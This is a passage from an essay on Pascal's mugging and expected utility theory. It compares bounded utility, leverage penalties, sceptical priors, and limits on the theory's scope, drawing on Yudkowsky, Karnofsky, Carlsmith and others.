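Convergence doesn't guarantee that there is a best option either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers versions of AIXI with general utility functions, and requires the function to be continuous so that an optimal policy exists. To see why, suppose an agent can press a button once. Pressing it at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/*t*, and never pressing it is worth 0. All the utilities lie between 0 and 1, but whatever step the agent chooses, the next would be better, and if it always waits, it gets 0.

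Bounding the utility function doesn't help with strange hypotheses that are *probable*, such as those about manipulators in the universal prior, because their probability doesn't depend on what anybody values. A bound may even make an agent more obedient to simulators, as in the story of the alien demands, because it limits the stakes in the unsimulated world.

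## Priors that rule out enormous payoffs

An agent that doesn't want to bound its utility can instead adopt a prior in which the probability of affecting N people falls as fast as N rises. But a prior is a view of what the world is probably like, so an agent that changes its prior to avoid bad decisions also changes what it believes.

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky considered a prior that penalises computations needing a lot of time or memory. It would make the mugger's threat very improbable, because carrying it out requires a vast computer. Yudkowsky called this a hack that solves the problem, but asked "is it true?" An agent with this prior should suspect that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a program needs much less memory to display the lights than to simulate the galaxies.

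### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposes penalising influence rather than population size. There may well be universes with 3↑↑↑↑3 people, but you are unlikely to be the one person whose choice settles the fate of all the rest. If one member of a population of a million decides what happens to everyone else, a member picked at random has a one-in-a-million chance of being that person.

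Yudkowsky gives a more careful version in *Pascal's Muggle* (2013). Suppose that each event depends on the decisions of at most ten people, and that each person's fate depends on at most ten such events. Then at most 100 people help decide any one person's fate. In a world of M people, there are at most 100M links between a decider and someone whose fate they help decide. Anyone who helps decide the fate of N people accounts for N links, so there can be at most 100M/N such people. A random person's chance of being one is at most 100/N.

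To see what this does to the mugger, drop the 100 and suppose that his story has a probability of 10^-12 before the penalty, whatever number he names:

| Lives promised | Expected lives without the penalty | Probability with the penalty | Expected lives with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-9 | 10^-15 | 10^-12 |
| 10^20 | 10^8 | 10^-32 | 10^-12 |
| 10^100 | 10^88 | 10^-112 | 10^-12 |

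The N in the payoff cancels the 1/N in the probability, so the offer is worth a trillionth of a life at any size.

The agent still needs a preference for short descriptions. If it gave the mugger's offer a probability of exactly 1/N, every offer would be worth one life, and in Yudkowsky's example it haggles him down to a five-hundredth of the people for a penny. It would also have to consider possible payoffs of N lives, N + 1 lives and so on, each adding one expected life, and the total would be infinite. With both penalties, a program of ℓ bits that puts N people in the agent's hands adds about

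$$N\times\frac{2^{-\ell}}{N}=2^{-\ell}$$

and these amounts can't add up to more than 1. The expected number of lives is finite even though utility is unbounded. De Blanc's theorems don't apply, because they need a computable floor under the probability of each hypothesis. No such floor exists here, since the probabilities shrink as fast as the outputs of short programs grow.

The penalty has two gaps. It counts people, so, as a commenter on *tactics against antipascal mugging* pointed out, it doesn't apply if a mugger threatens to make one person suffer with an intensity of 3↑↑↑3. It also assumes that you can have an equal chance of being each person, with the chances adding up to 1. In a discussion of *more on the linear utility hypothesis and the leverage prior*, one participant raised the possibility of an infinite universe that is much the same everywhere. No place in it would be easier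 to pick out than any other, and infinitely many equal chances can't add up to 1.

### How much evidence a human can receive

A leverage penalty still lets people believe that they matter a great deal. Yudkowsky supposes that the galaxies we can reach might support 10^80 centuries of life, and that all of it depends on the roughly 10^11 humans who have lived so far. The prior probability of being one of those humans is then about 10^-68. Evidence that doubles the odds counts as one bit, so it takes log₂ 10^68, or about 226 bits, to reach even odds. Human eyes send the brain about a million bits a second, so looking round a room provides enough evidence, as long as hardly anyone except early inhabitants of Earth ever sees such a room.

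That proviso fails if our descendants run ancestor simulations. If 10^20 simulated people see such a room for every real one, seeing it no longer shows that you are one of the real ones. If you think of yourself as a random draw from everyone who ever lives, seeing the room is even evidence for the simulations, since they make you about 10^20 times as likely to see it. Yudkowsky treats this as a separate question and denies that the penalty forces anyone to believe in simulations. Still, someone who adopts the penalty to dismiss the mugger may end up assigning a higher probability to Bostrom's conclusion.

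The trouble that gives Yudkowsky's essay its title starts with larger numbers. Suppose that N is a googolplex, which is 10 to the power of 10^100. The evidence needed for even odds is

$$\log_2 10^{10^{100}}=10^{100}\times\log_2 10\approx 3.3\times10^{100}\text{ bits}$$

Yudkowsky estimates that the evidence a human brain could take in over a century would favour a hypothesis by at most 10^(10^26) to 1, or about 3.3 × 10^26 bits. Overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take 10^74 times as many bits. The real limit is probably much lower, because there is always some chance that your neurons rearranged themselves at random and produced a false experience of the evidence, and that chance is far greater than one in a googolplex.

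In Yudkowsky's story, the mugger tears a burning hole in the sky, and his victim replies that this isn't enough evidence. Yudkowsky calls such a person a Pascal's Muggle, after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter novels. She can believe that the mugger has extraordinary powers, but she can never believe that he will use them to save a googolplex people if she pays.

A few days later, at work in a physics institute, she is shown some simple equations for dark energy by a colleague. The equations fit petabytes of telescope data exactly, but they also imply that our descendants could use dark energy to run about a googolplex people. Only about 100 billion people have lived so far, so someone alive today presumably controls at least one part in 10^13 of that future. Dividing a googolplex by 10^13 only subtracts 13 from an exponent of 10^100. The physicist therefore has to reject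 the equations, however well they fit.

Almost any other theory would then be more credible to her. A rival theory could copy the equations and add an arbitrary exception, under which dark energy can't power a computer. If the exception takes 1,000 bits, it makes the rival about 10^301 times less probable, which is trivial next to a googolplex. Or she could accept the equations and become certain that humanity will die out before it can use them. She would have no evidence for either conclusion, and would reach it only because the alternative would make her too important.

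Her behaviour may be more sensible than her beliefs. Suppose that the burning sky is a billion times as likely if the mugger is honest. The probability that he is honest rises from 1/N to 10^9/N, and the expected number of lives saved by paying him is

$$N\times\frac{10^9}{N}=10^9$$

She should hand over the five dollars whatever N he names, because the size of her response now depends on the strength of the evidence and not on N. By the same calculation, the physicist would take great care to keep humanity alive in case the equations are true.

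Yudkowsky thinks this is less stupid than refusing, but suspiciously clever, and he is rightly nervous about an agent that pays while remaining almost certain that it is doing no good. The agent ignores bare assertions, but once it has a little evidence it acts on a hypothesis to which it assigns probability 10^9/N, which is much the same behaviour that made unbounded utility look absurd.

### Changing the prior after a miracle

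Yudkowsky says that if the sky really did open, he would decide that his prior had been wrong. Suppose someone gives a claim a probability of 10^-100 and then sees evidence that favours it by ten billion to one. Bayes' theorem raises the probability to 10^-90. Yudkowsky thinks she should question both the evidence and the figure of 10^-100, because an agent with good priors shouldn't meet such a case until it is about ten billion days old. So he would pay the mugger only after seeing the hole in the sky.

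The mugger has an answer to this. The probability that he is honest can't be lower than the probability of the miracle multiplied by the probability that he is honest given the miracle. Suppose Yudkowsky gives the miracle a probability of 10^-9, and would give the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of being honest if it happened. His current probability that the mugger is honest must then be at least 10^-12. A trillionth of a googolplex is still an enormous number of lives, so Yudkowsky ought to pay now.

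Yudkowsky admits that refusing is incoherent and defends it on the grounds that he has limited computing power. A mathematician may give a theorem a probability of 50%, see a lemma that implies it, and raise the probability to 91% without learning anything new about the world, because she hadn't worked out what her axioms implied. This explains well how people revise their opinions, but it doesn't help much once the mugger has done the multiplication out loud, because Yudkowsky then knows exactly what his opinions imply.

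He also gives no rule for deciding when evidence should change the prior itself and when it should change only the probabilities that come from it, and he acknowledges that this part of the proposal is underspecified. He first called the whole problem "semi-open" and later changed that to "wide-open".

### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wanted a sceptical prior for a different reason. He thought experience supported it. One of his examples in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) is a beer-ranking website that gives each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site-wide average of 3.66 stars. A beer with three five-star reviews therefore scores about 3.97, and one with a hundred scores about 4.88.

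Karnofsky treats estimates of how much good an action does in the same way. Suppose that the values of possible actions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that an action is worth X, and the error in the estimate is also normal, with a standard deviation of *s*. Bayes' theorem averages the estimate and the prior mean, weighting each by one over its variance (the square of its standard deviation):

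$$\text{adjusted value}=\frac{X/s^2+0/1^2}{1/s^2+1/1^2}=\frac{X}{1+s^2}$$

An estimate of 10 with an error of 1 shrinks to 5. With an error of 10, it shrinks to about 0.1.

The mugger's figure, X, is so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X, so Karnofsky sets *s* equal to X. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1). This is 0.5 for a claim of 1, about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and about 0.001 for a claim of 1,000, so the mugger makes his offer worse by promising more. If we instead assumed a fixed 99.99% chance that the mugger was wrong, we would multiply X by 0.0001, and the offer would still get better without limit as X grew.

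As Toby Ord pointed out in the comments, Karnofsky's argument is about how to calculate expected values, not whether to maximise them. Ord agreed that estimates should shrink towards a prior, but denied that a normal or log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm is normally distributed) is the right prior in the mugger's case.

The choice of distribution matters a great deal. A normal distribution has very thin tails, meaning that extreme values are extraordinarily rare. This table multiplies X by the prior probability of a payoff of at least X, for a normal prior and for three others in which that probability falls as a power of X:

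| X | Normal prior | Falls as 1/X^1.5 | Falls as 1/X | Falls as 1/X^0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 × 10^-23 | 0.32 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10^-2,172 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10^-217,148 | 0.03 | 1 | 32 |

If the probability falls more slowly than 1/X, larger payoffs matter more, however improbable they are. A leverage penalty corresponds to the column where the figures stay at 1. The universal prior behaves more like the last column, since it gives a number like 3↑↑↑3 a probability far higher than one in 3↑↑↑3. Karnofsky considers the rate of fall the crucial question, and thinks any prior that falls more slowly than 1/X would have strange and problematic implications.

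*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply on LessWrong, argues that the normal prior is far too confident because it makes a value ten standard deviations above the mean about 10^22 times less probable than the mean. The reply cites Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving spending in rich ones. A normal prior gives a result seven standard deviations above the median a probability of one in hundreds of billions, so people who relied on it would have disbelieved in some programmes that already exist.

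Shulman also showed that such a prior implies humanity will almost certainly die out early or stagnate. If humanity has a reasonable chance of building a lasting civilisation, some past efforts to protect it were immensely valuable. The reply estimates that astronomers spent about $100 million on ruling out an imminent asteroid impact large enough to cause extinction, which had a prior chance of about one in a million per century. That saved a millionth of the whole future. But the prior rules out any charity that good, so it implies that humanity almost certainly has no such future. Shulman calls this the charity doomsday argument, and it is the dark-energy problem again with an ordinary bell curve in place of the leverage penalty.

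Karnofsky answered that every model is a simplification and that nobody had proposed a better one with different implications. He could also point out that ordinary charity may slightly improve humanity's chances of survival. If it does, a great future raises the value of ordinary charity as well as asteroid tracking, and asteroid tracking need not be so far ahead.

It is more doubtful that experience can justify such thin tails, because no one has observed an action's effects over a million years. The reply compares Karnofsky to someone who has seen a million white swans in the northern hemisphere. She may reasonably expect the first swan she sees in the southern hemisphere to be white, but she shouldn't put the chance of another colour at one in a million.

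It also suggests a way for people to test their own priors. Imagine a coin that always lands heads if an enormous future is real and we can protect it, and is otherwise fair. Someone who would change her mind after 40 heads in a row has a prior of roughly one in a trillion or higher, since 40 heads multiply the odds by about 10^12. Someone whose prior includes a leverage penalty for a googolplex lives would need more than 10^100 heads in a row.

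A prior with somewhat fatter tails can make large payoffs improbable while still letting evidence change an agent's mind. In one of the reply's examples, the chance that a charity saves at least X lives per million dollars falls as 1/X^1.5, starting from a minimum of 10 lives. The prior probability is one in 1,000 for a charity that saves at least 1,000 lives and one in a million for one that saves at least 100,000. Ordinary evidence can overcome odds of a million to one. People who run into a friend in a foreign country believe what they see, even though the meeting was less likely than that beforehand. An agent with this prior would also refuse the mugger a large payment for a bare assertion, because X multiplied by its probability falls as X grows. But an agent who adopts this prior must give up the universal prior.

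### Choosing beliefs to make decisions possible

Hanson has a counting argument for his penalty, and Karnofsky appeals to experience. Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for wanting a leverage penalty is that he can't see how expected utilities would converge without one. Critics call priors adopted for this kind of reason *dogmatic*. They say an agent should work out what the world is like before deciding what to do, whereas this reasoning treats some possibilities as improbable because expected utilities might not converge otherwise.

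Defenders of dogmatic priors compare them with Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If every sequence of 100 tosses was equally probable at the start, the chance of heads on the next toss is still one half, and the first 99 tosses have taught us nothing. To learn from them, we have to start by giving more probability to regular sequences. The defence of that assumption is that learning is impossible without it. If the world is regular, we do well by assuming so, and if it isn't, no other assumption would have served us better. We can't defend the assumption by saying that regularities have continued in the past, because that argument already relies on it.

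The defence of dogmatic priors follows the same steps. An agent should maximise expected utility, and in ethics twice as many lives should count twice as much. It can't compare its options if their expected utilities are infinite or undefined, so it should adopt a prior that keeps them finite. If the prior turns out to be wrong, the agent could never have chosen well anyway.

The comparison fails at that last step. An agent without Occam's razor can't learn anything, but an agent without a dogmatic prior can still learn and only has trouble adding up utilities. It could solve that problem by bounding its utility, which requires no belief about how large the future can be. It also wouldn't necessarily choose badly in a world with enormous payoffs, since someone who believed the dark-energy equations and had a bounded utility function could still work to keep humanity alive.

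Occam's razor also allows correction, since it gives complicated hypotheses a low probability that evidence can raise. The most extreme dogmatic priors give zero probability to affecting infinite value, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Suppose someone with such a prior wakes up in what looks exactly like the heaven of the Bible. After ten thousand years there, she must still be certain that it will end, or at least that nothing she does could ever affect how long it lasts.

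A defender can reply that a probability only describes how someone chooses between bets, so someone who assigns heaven probability zero expresses no opinion about it and can't be accused of wishful thinking. However, this view of probability usually rests on Savage's axioms, and anyone who accepts those must already have a bounded utility function, so she doesn't need a dogmatic prior to make her expected utilities finite.

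## What an absurd conclusion can refute

We can keep expected utility by giving up the universal prior and adopting a leverage penalty, or by capping utility, which changes what the agent wants. Critics respond to the same strange results by giving up expected utility instead. To choose between these responses, we need to know how strongly an unacceptable conclusion counts against each of its premises.

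### Sharing out the doubt

If premises lead to a contradiction, at least one of them is false, however attractive they look. Christiano's proof about unbounded utility has this form, because an agent who accepted its three principles would have to prefer a lottery to itself. Most results in the reductio are not contradictions. A distant civilisation could be choosing what we see, and someone can hand his wallet to a mugger without contradicting himself. Anyone who rejects these conclusions relies on a judgement that they are false or unacceptable. That judgement could be mistaken, so it is only evidence against the premises.

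Logic doesn't identify the false premise in either case, but probability theory can be used to divide the doubt among the premises. Suppose someone starts with the confidence shown in the second column below and treats the four premises as independent. The probability that all four are true is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 43%. The third column shows her confidence after the conclusion strikes her as absurd, if she thinks a conclusion is four times as likely to do so when it is false as when it is true. It also assumes, for simplicity, that this conclusion is false unless all four premises are true. The last column shows her confidence if she is certain that the conclusion is false.

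| Premise | At the start | Conclusion seems absurd | Conclusion is certainly false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility should settle every choice | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| Probabilities come from Bayesian updating | 95% | 93% | 91% |
| The universal prior, or one like it, is right | 60% | 41% | 29% |
| Computationalism is true | 80% | 70% | 65% |
| All four | 43% | 16% | 0% |

The last column comes from a short formula. If *J* is the probability that all the premises are true, then after learning that they aren't all true,

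$$P(\text{premise false})=\frac{1-P(\text{premise})}{1-J}$$

Every premise's chance of being false goes up by the same factor, 1/0.57, or about 1.76. A 5% doubt becomes 9% and a 40% doubt becomes 71%, so the least certain premise loses the most probability. The formula holds even when the premises aren't independent, although *J* is then harder to work out.

A critic might start with 50% confidence in expected utility and 95% in each of the other three premises. The same argument lowers his confidence in expected utility to 12%, and in each of the others only to 91%. Neither person has made a mistake. To use the reductio against expected utility, critics must first show on independent grounds that it was the weakest premise.

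The step from the premises to the conclusion can also be wrong. Wyeth, for instance, thinks the universal prior probably isn't malign in practice. If the person in the table starts out only 70% sure that the four premises lead to the absurd result, her confidence in that step should fall to 57% after she rejects the result. She ends up 93% confident in expected utility and 43% confident in the universal prior, instead of the 91% and 29% she would reach if she were certain of the step.

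Kruel argued in *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* that people should discount the logical implications of their theories when those implications call for extraordinary actions, even if this means drawing arbitrary lines. Yudkowsky replied that someone who rejects a conclusion should be able to say which premise or step she disagrees with. Another commenter answered that we can be sure a perpetual-motion machine won't work long before we find the flaw in its design. A third suggested a compromise that seems right. You don't have to accept a conclusion just because you can't find the flaw, but failing to find it should bother you, because it shows that you don't understand the subject.

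Kruel added that an argument with many premises can have an improbable conclusion even if each premise is probable. Ten independent premises that are each 90% likely have only a 35% chance of all being true. This is enough for someone who only wants to know what to believe, but an agent who maximises expected utility with no limit on the stakes would act on the conclusion at 35%, and even at one in a trillion. Kruel therefore still has to reject something to avoid acting on it.

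### What the theorem leaves open

The LessWrong post *Why you must maximize expected utility* claims, citing von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, that anyone trying to steer the future in a consistent direction must be an expected-utility maximiser. A defender can agree and still deny that the reductio counts against the theory. The axioms don't mention the universal prior or computationalism, and the theorem leaves the probabilities and utilities to the agent. If a woman refuses every mugger's offer, however large, and her preferences meet the axioms, then she also maximises expected utility, with a utility function under which no promise outweighs keeping her wallet.

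This defence could make the theory empty. A rock might count as maximising a utility function that rewards sitting still. A man who has paid a dollar each time to swap an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for an apple might say that he enjoys swapping fruit. Carlsmith replies that it is hard to work out what someone prefers, but that once we know, the theory does rule out some sets of preferences. No utility function can rank puppies above flowers, flowers above mud and mud above puppies. And if the man doesn't really enjoy swapping fruit, he has spent three dollars and gained nothing, even if he claims otherwise.

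So the theory rules some things out, but not enough to settle the disputed cases. Two people with the same evidence can both satisfy the axioms even if one devotes her life to pleasing simulators and the other never thinks about them. The theorem gives no grounds for criticising either. In the discussion of *How does real world expected utility maximization work?*, a commenter told Kruel that people don't choose utilities to get the answer they want, but try to find out what they want. Kruel asked what would be irrational about playing the lottery all day if he assigned enough utility to being rich by winning the lottery. The commenter's advice is good, but the formula includes no method for following it.

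The critics are therefore right that expected utility is not a complete guide to action, but this complaint weakens their reductio. If the theory leaves the prior and the utilities open, the absurd verdicts depend on which ones people choose, and someone who chooses differently may avoid them. A theory can also be incomplete without being false. Logic, for example, leaves open which premises to believe, and nobody considers that a refutation of it.

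Defenders of expected utility also have to apply the theorem consistently. If they use it to persuade a student to spend her career on a project with a one-in-a-million chance of success, they can't tell the mugger that it has nothing to do with chances and stakes. Carlsmith noticed that people seemed to like expected utility when it favoured a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives, but rejected it for much smaller chances, which they called "Pascalian" without saying what the difference was. Carlsmith doesn't know either. His best guess is that it has to do with bounded utility, though he doesn't expect to like the details.

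The defence also has a gap, because someone whose values really have no upper limit may have to change the axioms themselves. The infinite expectations that Ord assigns to gambles violate continuity because even a trillionth of an infinite value is better than any finite good, not because of her prior.

### When strangeness is evidence

The factor of four in the table was an assumption about how well a feeling of absurdity tracks falsehood. Many people once found it absurd that the Earth moves, that humans descend from other animals and that a moving clock runs slow, which is a reason to follow arguments even when their conclusions seem absurd. Perpetual-motion machines and failed prophecies are a reason to distrust such arguments, since some of them came with long and ingenious reasoning.

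Both sides choose their examples with hindsight. Suppose philosophers and scientists had argued for 1,000 strange conclusions, of which ten were true, and textbooks mentioned only those ten. A student would think strangeness was no reason for doubt, although 99% of the strange conclusions were false. The scientific cases also differ from those in the reductio. Physicists can confirm by measurement that moving clocks run slow, but no measurement can distinguish our universe from a perfect simulation of it. The history of science is a good reason to investigate strange ideas, but a weaker reason to act on the ones we can't test.

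How strange an idea seems also varies from person to person. In the interview *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), Rob Wiblin says that the idea of living in a simulation made sense to him the first time he heard it. Carlsmith, who had written a thesis chapter defending a version of the argument, says that at a gut level he still thinks it is "bullshit". One commenter on Kruel's post worried that people who hold a theory for a long time come to find its implications natural and no longer object when they should. He suggested keeping a record of one's old intuitions and checking against it now and then, but the record can't show whether the old or the new intuitions are right when they differ.

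A feeling of absurdity deserves more weight when there is a reason behind it. Carlsmith is sure that he isn't a Boltzmann brain, partly because nearly all of them are about to fall apart. He says he objects to the idea because it is wrong, not because it is too weird. The argument for being a Boltzmann brain resembles the argument for being simulated, so if the first goes wrong, the second may too. He treats the resemblance as a warning, though he has found no obvious flaw in the simulation argument.

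Discomfort can also have several causes at once. *Model Uncertainty, Pascalian Reasoning and Utilitarianism* mentions both that people are bad at building accurate models and that there is social pressure against unusual arguments. Only the first would justify lowering the probability of an extreme conclusion drawn from a model, and the paper's author can't tell how much each contributes. The blogger Scott Alexander had more direct evidence that his own judgement was unreliable. When he was younger, he would find a conspiracy theory convincing, then read a rebuttal and find that convincing too. He decided that feeling convinced was weak evidence and began to trust the experts instead, which he calls "epistemic learned helplessness". Someone with the same record should be less confident in an argument's premises even before she reaches its conclusion.

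The opposite ideal is to take ideas seriously. When we change a belief, we should reconsider everything connected with it, so a change in our views about physics may change our views about how to live. A person who loses her religious faith, for example, has many other opinions to reconsider. This is a reasonable ideal, but it also means that we should doubt an idea when it implies something we have good reason to think false, including something about how we should act.

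Effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways of doing good, often call the path from plausible premises to extreme conclusions "the train to crazy town". Carlsmith dislikes the image because calling the ideas crazy prejudges them, and a train suggests a single line on which the only choice is where to get off. He thinks there are many routes, that people who reject some of the early ideas can still run into the later problems, and that the track often just ends. He prefers a colleague's image of a philosophical wilderness.

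Carlsmith treats a strange result as a clue that he has something to learn, but he wants to understand an idea much better before he changes his life because of it. Before he studied the simulation argument, he thought it was interesting but assumed it had problems he hadn't heard about. After writing a paper on it, he trusted his own view of its structure more, though he didn't think other people should just take his word for it.

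This is sensible, but it fits awkwardly with expected utility theory, which has no separate standard for action. If the stakes are large enough, the same 1% probability that justifies reading a book about an idea also justifies reorganising one's life around it. Carlsmith's higher standard must therefore mean either that our considered probabilities should be much lower than the arguments suggest, or that we shouldn't act by multiplying them by the stakes. He seems willing to accept the second, since he tells Wiblin and colleagues that people aren't expected-utility reasoners of this kind and can still decide to eat lunch if their model of themselves stops producing decisions.

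### Standards and procedures

Kruel's regress, in which an agent must first calculate whether to calculate, is one practical objection to expected utility. Another is that calculating can do harm beyond the time it takes. Someone who runs her life by explicit sums may forget what matters most to her because she can't put a number on it. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* grants that an immensely complicated function could in principle model a person's preferences. But infinitely many other models could too, so the question is which is the most useful and the least likely to mislead. According to the post, utility functions suit the design of an AI, which we want to be predictable and to have stable preferences.

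The usual reply is that a standard for judging actions need not be a procedure for choosing them. The best route to work may be the fastest one, but a driver who compares every possible route before leaving will arrive late. Chappell (2022) makes a similar point about utilitarian ethics in *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism*. It would be foolish to do something disreputable whenever a crude calculation favoured it, and Chappell says no sound utilitarian recommends this. The reply resolves Kruel's regress, because calculating is itself an action, and the standard counts the time and effort it takes.

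Defenders still need a reason to accept expected utility as the standard. In *Maximum Expected Utility as a Normative Ideal*, published on Vaden Masrani's blog, a writer called Mauricio answers Masrani's objection that single events have no objective probability. For example, North and South Korea will either go to war in the next ten years or not, and there is no series of trials in which to count the wars. Mauricio replies that the universe is infinite, or at least so vast that huge numbers of people with nearly the same information and values are making nearly the same choice. If the choice is whether to invest in Seoul, investing turns out well for some of them and badly for others. If we think of ourselves as the decision-making algorithm we share with them, choosing the option with the best average result is almost certain to give the best total.

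This argument relies on ideas that the reductio puts in doubt. Someone who responds to the reductio by doubting that she is an algorithm, wherever it runs, can no longer use the argument to justify maximising expected utility. The argument is also weakest for the gambles that produce the absurd conclusion. If there are 10^20 copies of a person and each accepts an independent 10^-30 chance of a prize, the expected number of winners is 10^-10, so almost certainly nobody wins. Infinitely many copies would remove that problem but make the total value infinite, so Mauricio switches to the average value per region of the universe.

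Copies don't help when the uncertain fact is the same for all of them. Carlsmith's example is a bet on some digits of pi, which either every copy wins or every copy loses. A bet on whether the laws of physics permit endless computation may be similar. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rely on copies, so this is a problem for Mauricio's argument but not for every defence of expected utility.

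The distinction between standards and procedures is less helpful when the standard itself has strange implications, and the reductio is about an ideal agent. A defender may say that humans reason so badly about enormous stakes that following common sense will give them better results, even by the ideal standard. Suppose that ordinary charity does one unit of good, that a speculative project would do 10^30 units if the argument for it were correct, and that only one such argument in a million is correct. Following the argument is still worth 10^24 units in expectation. Common sense does better only if the mistaken arguments do comparable harm or if the stakes are limited. If no project could do more than 1,000 units of good, following the argument would be worth only a thousandth of a unit, but common sense would then do better because of the limit, not because of the distinction between standards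 and procedures.

If every option has an undefined expected utility, the distinction between a standard and a decision procedure doesn't help. Adopting a procedure is an action, so a standard that can't rank actions can't rank procedures either.

*The train to crazy town* (Chappell 2026) considers how to act when we are unsure which moral outlook is right. We could weight each option's stakes under each outlook by that outlook's credibility, and perhaps put everything into the option that scores highest. Chappell thinks this may suit ideal agents but is too risky for the rest of us. The alternative is to divide our resources among the outlooks roughly in proportion to their credibility. A donor with $1,000 who gives 90% credence to an outlook that favours nearby needs, and 10% to one that favours a speculative project, would then give $900 to nearby needs and $100 to the project. A donor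 who weighed the stakes instead would give all $1,000 to the project if its stakes were more than nine times as large.

Dividing the money prevents all of it from going to a possibility with a small credence, and it could well be the wiser policy. But if the justification for dividing it is that doing so has the highest expected utility, a large enough stake will overturn it, and if the justification is something else, expected utility isn't the final standard. Nor will advice for non-ideal agents satisfy a critic who thinks the verdict is absurd even for an ideal one.

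### Accepting, revising or limiting

Peter McLaughlin's *Getting on a different train* uses an argument by the economist Tyler Cowen to explain why it is so hard to stop partway. Suppose option A is better than option B in every respect except, perhaps, how much utility it contains. If we keep adding utility to B and change nothing else, either B eventually becomes better than A, or each extra unit counts for so much less that no amount is ever enough. Cowen's argument is about moral theories that can compare any two options, but Pascal's mugging has the same structure, with ever larger promises in place of the added utility. Weighing several moral theories by their credibility doesn't avoid the problem, because a theory with enormous stakes can still outweigh the rest.

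Someone who *accepts the conclusion* lets B win. She must explain why so many people's judgement is wrong. Unreliable intuitions about small probabilities are a plausible part of the answer, but they don't explain everything. Thomas Hurka imagines a button with a 51% chance of doubling all the utility in existence and a 49% chance of destroying it. Each press multiplies expected utility by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so an agent who maximises it should keep pressing. After 100 presses, expected utility is about seven times higher than at the start, but the chance that anything still exists is about 6 in 10^30. Someone who refuses to press 100 times may understand these figures, so her refusal need not come from misjudging small probabilities.

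Accepting a theory's conclusion also requires the theory to reach one. Carlsmith describes a friend who said he bit all the bullets before hearing what the next one was. Carlsmith doesn't object to this in principle, and his thesis argues that we should consider accepting the Presumptuous Philosopher, a case in which a philosopher becomes nearly certain, without doing any experiment, that the universe has more observers rather than fewer. But he thinks infinite cases end the hope that followers of a simple theory need only be brave, because the theory often gives no answer in those cases. De Blanc's agents likewise have no verdict to accept.

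*Revising a premise* is consistent with the arithmetic in the table if we revise the premise we were least sure of. A commenter on Kruel's post recommended changing the utilities, because human values are complicated and poorly understood, whereas the rules of reasoning are simple and rest on mathematics. Another objected that we could never be sure where the limit on utility was, so the mugger could promise more. Someone replied that we could average over the possible limits. If a person is 99% sure that no outcome is worth more than 1,000 units, and otherwise thinks the limit is a million, her average limit is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 units. She can still reject promises with a low enough probability. According to the reply, if the average is infinite, she never had a bounded utility function.

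Those who revise a premise must show that the new one is independently credible. Otherwise they resemble the astronomers who kept adding small circles to the planets' orbits to keep the Earth at the centre. A revision may also solve only part of the problem, since a limit on utility doesn't make simulators any less probable. Some philosophers revise the expected-value formula itself. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, argues that our evidence gives humanity's future no expected value, just as a Cauchy distribution has no average because its tails are so fat. None of the proposed extensions of the theory can handle this case, so he adds a new one rather than abandon the theory, partly to save the case for longtermism.

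*Limiting the theory's scope* means denying that it applies to every choice. Cowen told MacAskill that utilitarian reasoning is a "mid-scale theory", useful for judging rent control or tariffs but not for deciding how to live or what to do about infinities. McLaughlin is more than 60% confident in something like this. On this view, as we add utility to B, A and B eventually become incomparable, and we have to use judgement. This gives up von Neumann and Morgenstern's completeness axiom. The drawback is that someone who can't compare A with B may swap A for B, and then B for something slightly worse than A. She can avoid this by remembering what she gave up, but then her choices depend on her past as well as on her options.

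MacAskill answered that we should be more ambitious, and suggested that advanced AI might one day make ethics easy. McLaughlin replies that even the smartest AI couldn't remove a contradiction between our principles, and could only recommend which one to drop. It is harder to say where the theory stops applying. We could use a principle until its results get too crazy, or until it conflicts with another principle, but McLaughlin admits that none of the many rules of thumb like these is fully satisfactory. A higher principle for deciding where to stop would have the same difficulties as the theory it was meant to limit.

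It can be reasonable to limit where we apply expected utility without knowing exactly where it fails. Engineers relied on Newton's mechanics for two centuries before anyone knew at what speeds it fails. But relativity eventually explained both why Newton's theory had worked and where it stopped working, and nobody has done this for expected utility. The lack of an explanation matters most for the cases people disagree about, such as a one-in-a-million chance of preventing human extinction, because those are the cases where it is least clear whether expected utility still applies.

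Someone who limits the theory must also say what to do beyond the limit. Carlsmith would leave most of these questions to our descendants and concentrate on helping civilisation become wiser and more capable. He asks whether an argument about simulators or infinities points to anything clearly better than that. He admits that this approach isn't safe, since our descendants may discover too late that we should have acted differently. He compares ignoring a question to staying at home on election day, since somebody wins anyway.
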